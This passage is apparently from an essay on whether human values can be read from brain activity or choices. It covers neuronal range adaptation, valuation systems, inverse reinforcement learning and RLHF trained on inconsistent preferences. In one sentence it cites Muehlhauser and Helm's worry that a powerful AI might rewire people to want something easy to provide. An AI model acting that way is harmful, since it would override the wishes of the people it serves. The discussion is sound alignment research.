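Here V is the value of the juice on offer, ΔV is the range of values in that session, c is the baseline rate and k is the maximum increase in the rate. A juice worth 2 raises the rate by the full k when values range from 0 to 2, but by only a fifth of k when they range from 0 to 10. The Padoa-Schioppa article that the commenter cited as evidence for absolute coding reported this adaptation.

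Range adaptation also undermines a line in the tutorial's summary, where Muehlhauser wrote that human utilities are numbers from 0 to 1,000 measured in nerve impulses per second. Some readers disliked this at the time, one of them because LessWrong used "utility" to mean something less simple. If neurons adapt, a given firing rate can stand for a good ice cream in one setting and a good car in another, so an AI could not infer from the firing rate alone how much someone wants something.

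The monkeys' neurons adapt to the range of juice amounts on offer, so if the brain just compared raw firing rates, an experimenter could create any preference by changing the ranges. Suppose juice A comes in amounts from 0 to 2 drops and juice B in amounts from 0 to 5. One drop of A then produces half the maximum firing rate, as do 2.5 drops of B. If B's range grows to 10, it takes 5 drops of B to match one of A.

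Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, tested this in 220 sessions. They halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through each session and measured how many drops of juice B the monkeys treated as equal to one drop of juice A. If choices depended on comparing raw firing rates, that number should have changed by a factor of 2. The average ratio between the two halves of a session was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

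This is better evidence against the inference in Muehlhauser's post than anything in the comments. The neurons used a relative code but the monkeys' preferences stayed the same, so some later stage must correct for the adaptation. Rustichini and colleagues propose that the connections to later neurons rescale the signal. They also show mathematically that adaptation helps an animal choose well, because the neurons then use their full range of firing rates to separate the available options. In a related experiment, monkeys took the less valuable option in 8.7% of trials. In simulations, making their choices half as sensitive to differences between the offers roughly tripled the value they lost.

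The correction may not always be complete. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that framing effects could arise if it lags behind the adaptation, though they did not test this. Other experiments have found that preferences do shift with the range. In *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* (2021), the monkeys' utility curves shifted with the rewards on offer. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (2024) links this kind of inconsistency to neurons, using the model that best predicted both how orbitofrontal neurons adapt and how people's choices between gambles shift. In this model, the connections between neurons reorganize as the brain combines gains and losses into one value, so adaptation might be a by-product of how the brain constructs value.

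Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) report in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* that the neurons adapt only partially. Their firing rates therefore retain some information about value on a wider scale.

Human brains probably adapt too. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, people in a brain scanner chose between a fixed payment now and various later payments, whose values covered either a narrow or a wide range. The signals were consistent with range adaptation in several regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, where Muehlhauser had located the common scale of value in April. So the prediction Glimcher made to him about the medial prefrontal cortex looks correct.

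### Dividing by the alternatives

For the areas that make the choice, Muehlhauser favored a mechanism called divisive normalization. David Heeger had found that neurons in the visual cortex respond to a feature in proportion to its strength divided by the activity of their neighbors, which makes edges stand out. Applied to choice, a simple version is

Rᵢ = Vᵢ / (σ + V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ),

where Rᵢ is the response to option i, the Vs are the values of all n options and σ is a constant. Take two options worth 10 and 8, with σ = 2. The responses are 10/20 = 0.5 and 8/20 = 0.4. Add ten options worth 5 each, and they fall to 10/70 ≈ 0.14 and 8/70 ≈ 0.11. The better option still ranks first, so the formula alone produces no cycles. But the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.03, and if the neurons are as noisy as before, people will pick the wrong option more often.

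Muehlhauser's behavioral evidence for this was a study of shoppers at a table of jams. In it, 30% of those who saw 6 flavors bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. This is weak support, because buying nothing is not the same as choosing the wrong jam, and because the result has not held up well. A commenter on the tutorial pointed out that the psychologist Benjamin Scheibehenne and his colleagues had run ten experiments and found very little sign that variety causes problems. When they pooled all the studies they could find, extra options made no important difference on average.

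There is better evidence that some neurons compare options directly. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two images one after the other, each standing for a reward of a certain value. When the second image appeared, many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two. This complicates menu invariance, since these neurons are in the same region. A region that both values options and compares them would contain neurons of both kinds.

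### Whether the brain computes value at all

Hayden and Niv doubt an assumption shared by everyone in the 2011 discussion, that choosing means assigning each option a value and taking the highest. They accept that brains can compute values on a common scale when needed, but argue that brains do not do so by default. A person choosing between an orange and a car does not need to know what either is worth. Shoppers often compare options one feature at a time and stop when one option wins. Bee swarms choose nest sites well even though each scout samples only three or four of about 20 relevant features, and samples them poorly.

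Their alternative is that brains often learn directly what to do. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, a system that strengthens whichever action turns out better than expected may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It will always choose well, but its weights do not show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. An AI that searched such a brain for a ranking of outcomes would find only a habit of taking the third action.

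Hayden and Niv argue that neurons whose firing tracks value may not encode it, since attention, vigor and the planned movement also track value. When an experiment uses only a few juices, neurons that identify each juice can also seem, by chance, to encode its value. Hayden and Niv also point to a 1999 experiment in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when it was paired with a better one and strongly when it was paired with a worse one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain that result by range adaptation. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the neurons encode preference, after the comparison has taken place.

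They propose a test that could help decide the matter. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice presented together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had run this test.

Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, by contrast, describes a "broad consensus" that neurons represent values explicitly. This view has gained some causal evidence since 2021. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak electrical stimulation of the region in monkeys disrupted the comparison between juices without changing the value of either offer. This is hard to explain if the neurons only reflect choices made elsewhere. But it does not show that the neurons use a single scale for all goods. Hayden and Niv dispute that they do, and someone hoping to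 read a utility function from the brain would need such a scale.

The value theory still had supporters in 2025. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats it as established that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the value of rewards. It adds that satiety with one reward lowers the value of that reward but not of others, so animals switch between foods. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), which traces how ideas about the region have changed, describes the theory as holding that the region values options using both sensory and non-sensory inputs. In that version, the brain can value a bank balance or a 140-volt shock even though the senses don't detect either one.

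## A partial answer in 2012 and the problem of inferring human values since

The disease experiment creates an exact contradiction for a machine that tries to learn a utility function from people's choices. Let the utility of saving no one be 0 and the utility of saving all 600 be 1. The gamble is then worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅓. Anyone who prefers the sure program must give "200 live" a utility above ⅓, and anyone who prefers the gamble must give it a utility below ⅓. The majority took the sure program under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording, which requires

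u(200 live) > ⅓ and u(200 live) < ⅓.

Either inequality can hold on its own. A cautious person might set the number at 0.5, and someone who badly wants to save everyone might set it at 0.2. But no number satisfies both inequalities, so no utility function over outcomes fits a person whose choice changes with the wording. Assigning utilities to descriptions instead would only build in the sensitivity to wording that worried Muehlhauser in 2011.

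### Three systems that value options

In January 2012 Muehlhauser offered a possible solution in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a post he wrote in two hours. He suggested that people may violate the axioms of utility theory because several brain systems value the same options differently and all influence the choice. If people would on reflection disown every system but one, and that one had something like a utility function, an AI could use that function and ignore the other systems.

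He took the neuroscience from a 2011 chapter by Peter Dayan, which describes three systems. The model-based system learns how the world works and searches through the consequences of possible actions to find the best action. The model-free system stores how well each action has worked in the past and favors the ones that worked well. The Pavlovian system makes animals approach things like food and withdraw from unpleasant things, whether or not this helps them.

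Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and someone then poisons the cheese. The model-based system can foresee the poisoned cheese and stop pressing. The model-free system has stored a value for pressing the lever but nothing about the cheese, so it still favors pressing. The Pavlovian system fails differently. In a 1986 experiment, animals could not help approaching food that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated.

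Planning takes a lot of computation, and Muehlhauser regarded the model-free and Pavlovian systems as approximations to it that take less. He first wrote that he "would" accept an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences as his own values, then changed "would" to "might". He acknowledged that nobody knew how the brain combines the three systems, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function, as his suggestion requires.

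Dayan points out in his chapter that the systems can favor different actions even if they share one utility function for outcomes. The animal at the lever has out-of-date information about the lever, not a second set of values that includes eating poison. In cases like this, ignoring the model-free system loses nothing of value.

Yudkowsky suspected that other cases would be different. Keeping only the coherent part would make coherent extrapolated volition much easier, but he expected someone to then announce that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One commenter explained that this could happen because natural selection acted only on the systems' combined output. Suppose people would agree that some outcome is worth at least 20. The model-based system might give it only 5, because another system had supplied the other 15 throughout evolution. An AI that extracted only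 the model-based system would then badly undervalue that outcome. Another reader asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. If they come from built-in likes and dislikes, an AI can't discard those and keep the goals.

A broader objection was that people, on reflection, would reject most of what all three systems compute, because a brain's valuations do not easily translate into how a person should decide. Muehlhauser replied that his proposal to extrapolate the model-based system's preferences already meant rejecting most of its current output. He later conceded that extracting preferences and then extrapolating them might not work, and that he wasn't sure the three systems would matter for CEV at all.

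The post answers part of the question from August 2011. The blue-minimizing robot lacked a system that represents outcomes and picks actions to bring them about, and a person who has one can want a state of affairs. But the post does not explain the disease experiment. The students were probably not relying on habit, since few people have ever chosen between such programs, and the model-based system is the one that compares imagined outcomes. A Pavlovian recoil from the word "die" could explain their choices, but Muehlhauser gave no evidence for this. If the model-based system values 200 survivors differently under the two wordings, isolating that system does not remove the contradiction.

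### Whether the three systems held up

Muehlhauser called this the leading theory of choice, and a version of it is still common. In 2024, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* described the prevailing view as being that people learn from rewards through two distinct neural systems, one goal-directed and one habitual. But some researchers, including Collins and Cockburn in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), had already criticized such two-way divisions.

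The model-free system now looks the most doubtful of the three, at least in people. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analyzed seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three actions was correct for each of two to six images. A model-free learner lowers the value of an action each time it fails, so it should become less likely to repeat a mistake. People avoided their past mistakes when there were few images, but mostly did not when there were six, which strains working memory. In two datasets, their late errors with six images tended to be ones they had already made more often.

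The model that fit best combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens whatever action a person takes, whether or not it succeeds. The habit process learns nothing useful alone, but working memory steers people toward correct actions often enough that the habit process comes to favor them too. The result looks like learning from reward. Collins tested only simple tasks, so the finding may not extend to all habits. If it does, one of Muehlhauser's three "valuation systems" does not compute values, and an AI would have even less reason to consult it.

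Another possibility is that the systems aren't separate. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, Okitsu and Sakai (2026) built a single system in which model-based and model-free learning work together. In simulations, it reproduced both habits and Pavlovian effects. The behavior alone is therefore not good evidence for independent systems, though the simulations don't show that brains work this way. If the brain has only one integrated system, researchers can't isolate a model-based part and read a utility function from it.

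### Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal

Muehlhauser and Louie Helm used much of the same neuroscience in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) to argue that human values are hard to specify. They noted that the brain may add up separate values for an object's properties, and that its reference point can change with attention or with who owns the object. They also argued that people cannot simply report their values. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

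They thought it would be dangerous to tell a very powerful AI to satisfy human desires as they are. No world can satisfy incoherent preferences, so the AI might do better by rewiring people to want something easy to provide, such as lying quietly on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm instead recommended ideal preference theories, such as CEV, which define what is good for people as what they would want under better conditions, such as with full information. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that reflection would remove contradictions and make values simpler, but they left open which method of extrapolation to use and whether it would lead to a single set of values.

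Muehlhauser and Helm also proposed a research plan for inferring the hidden utility function. In 2004 two computer scientists, Nielsen and Jensen, had published algorithms that learn a utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random deviations. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to attribute them to the other valuation systems instead, and to use neuroscience to predict when those systems override the model-based one. This is an improvement in principle, because the effects of framing are predictable rather than random. But the plan assumes that the model-based system's valuation is correct whenever the systems conflict.

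### Values without a utility function

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that inconsistency was "far from being the most serious problem" with utility functions as a model of human values. A utility function summarizes a person's choices but leaves out the reasons for them. In one test, three-year-olds know they will get the treats on the tray they don't point at, yet they often point at the tray with five treats and get only two. A model based on their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats. Utility functions also leave out whether people enjoy what they choose, and they cannot represent how values change.

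They also don't help people apply old values to new situations. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the airplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change made sense if landowners mostly cared about using their land, but an AI that knew only that they preferred unlimited ownership could not have worked that out.

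Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with past rewards and now value for their own sake. Much of that value lies in the positive or negative feelings attached to them. On this account, love and friendship would matter to people largely because of learned feelings rather than planning, which supports Yudkowsky's suspicion. The account does not remove the contradiction in the disease problem, because the feelings depend on context, and "saved" and "die" could easily evoke different ones.

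### Why behavior is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. The usual versions assume that people choose well apart from random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior π:

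p(R) = π.

The planner p includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior π and has to infer both p and the reward function R, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior does not determine them. Some planner connects any behavior to any reward function, because a planner can ignore R and produce π regardless. Their argument allows at least four explanations for someone whose choice changes with the wording of the disease problem.

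| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To save lives | Fairly well, but swayed by wording |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To lose lives | By the first planner's method, but reversed |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |

All four predict the same choices in every situation, so watching the person for longer will not help to choose among them. A reader of the 2012 post had already suggested giving a utility of 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. Another reader called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", because one can only write it down after seeing the behavior. The explanation that the person wants to lose lives fits the behavior because two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

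Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation would not single out the sensible one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program for "he wants to do exactly what he does" needs little beyond a description of the behavior, so it is close to the shortest possible. "He wants to lose lives" takes about as long to describe as "he wants to save lives", since it adds only the two reversals. The sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is, so they conjectured that it is longer than the shortest ones.

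The result holds even if the observer knows the person's behavior and environment perfectly, and real observers know less. It does assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. People can still know what others want. They judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think an AI would need some too.

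One such assumption might be that a change of wording alone should not change a choice. An AI could then conclude that someone who switches in the disease problem has made a mistake, but not which choice was the mistake. Brain recordings could help, because the theorem covers only behavior, and they might rule out the idea that a person is trying to lose lives. They still would not show that the model-based system's values are the ones that should count. The AI could also ask people which choice they stand by, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

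### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, concluded that AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They criticized the standard model of human choice, in which the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)]).

Here E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. The formula allows for mistakes, but not for ones that depend on how the options are worded, such as framing effects. Researchers could add known biases to the model, but they might miss some. They could have the AI learn the biases along with the preferences, but then Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies.

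Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. They propose that an AI follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on those standards. Inconsistent preferences can then do less harm. For instance, a good medical assistant could tell a patient both the survival rate and the death rate for a treatment and leave the choice to the patient, without needing to know the patient's utility function.

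The proposal does not remove the problem entirely, because people who negotiate standards may also be swayed by their wording. It suits the world Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, with many AI systems in limited roles, whereas Muehlhauser was thinking of a single AI powerful enough to reshape the world, which would have to rank outcomes somehow.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their criticism and adds that the usual training methods use a snapshot of preferences that does not update as people and the world change.

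### Training AI on inconsistent judgments

Preferences are still the main material for training chatbots to behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people called annotators compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the reward model is

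P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers.

The disease experiment shows how this formula handles a framing effect. About 47% of all the students chose the sure program, so a reward model that ignores the wording scores that program about 0.1 below the gamble. If twice as many students had seen the "saved" wording, the sure program would score about 0.2 above the gamble, although nobody's preferences had changed. A reward model that takes the wording into account scores the sure program 0.94 above the gamble under "saved" and 1.27 below it under "die", so it learns the framing effect as if it were a human value.

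According to *CogBias* (2026), two studies from 2024 found framing effects in language models comparable to those in humans, and sometimes larger ones in models trained to follow instructions. Those models are now old, and instruction training may not be what causes the effects, since models also learn from vast amounts of human writing.

Some contradictions appear only when developers combine different people's preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can represent a cycle like this. Each annotator's ranking is coherent, so even if every person had a coherent utility function, the group might not.

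Individual annotators are often unsure of their own judgments too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment with swapped faces that Muehlhauser and Helm had cited. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers. In 200 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked for their reasons. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant, after choosing an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

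This suggests that many of these preferences were too weak for people to defend, and that asking annotators for their reasons is a poor way to check their preferences. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. People may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, or notice the swap and say nothing, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of it.

Wu then reversed some of the labels in a standard dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger one took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual measure, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong. Errors did the most harm in close comparisons, where people are probably least sure of their preferences. When half the labels were wrong, picking the highest-scoring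 answer was no better than picking at random, even though the top score kept rising as the number of answers grew.

These percentages do not estimate how bad current data is, because real annotators do not reverse their labels at random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two existing datasets. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would mostly average out, so these shifts suggest that the inconsistent annotators lean in a particular direction. The shifts do not prove that the remaining annotators are right, since people who answer consistently may also hold different values.

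Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators often do have preferences. Many comparisons have one clearly better answer, and someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on. They would test whether each judgment stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, and would drop or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them. Such tests would detect the switch in answers to the disease problem.

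Correcting the judgments is more ambitious than filtering them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for modeling the biases in human feedback so that a reward model can learn from the feedback without absorbing the biases. It also acknowledges that it is difficult to claim to recover someone's true preference when they expressed a different one. When an annotator switches between the disease programs, a model of the bias has to specify which answer the annotator would have given without it, and the annotator's choices do not show this.
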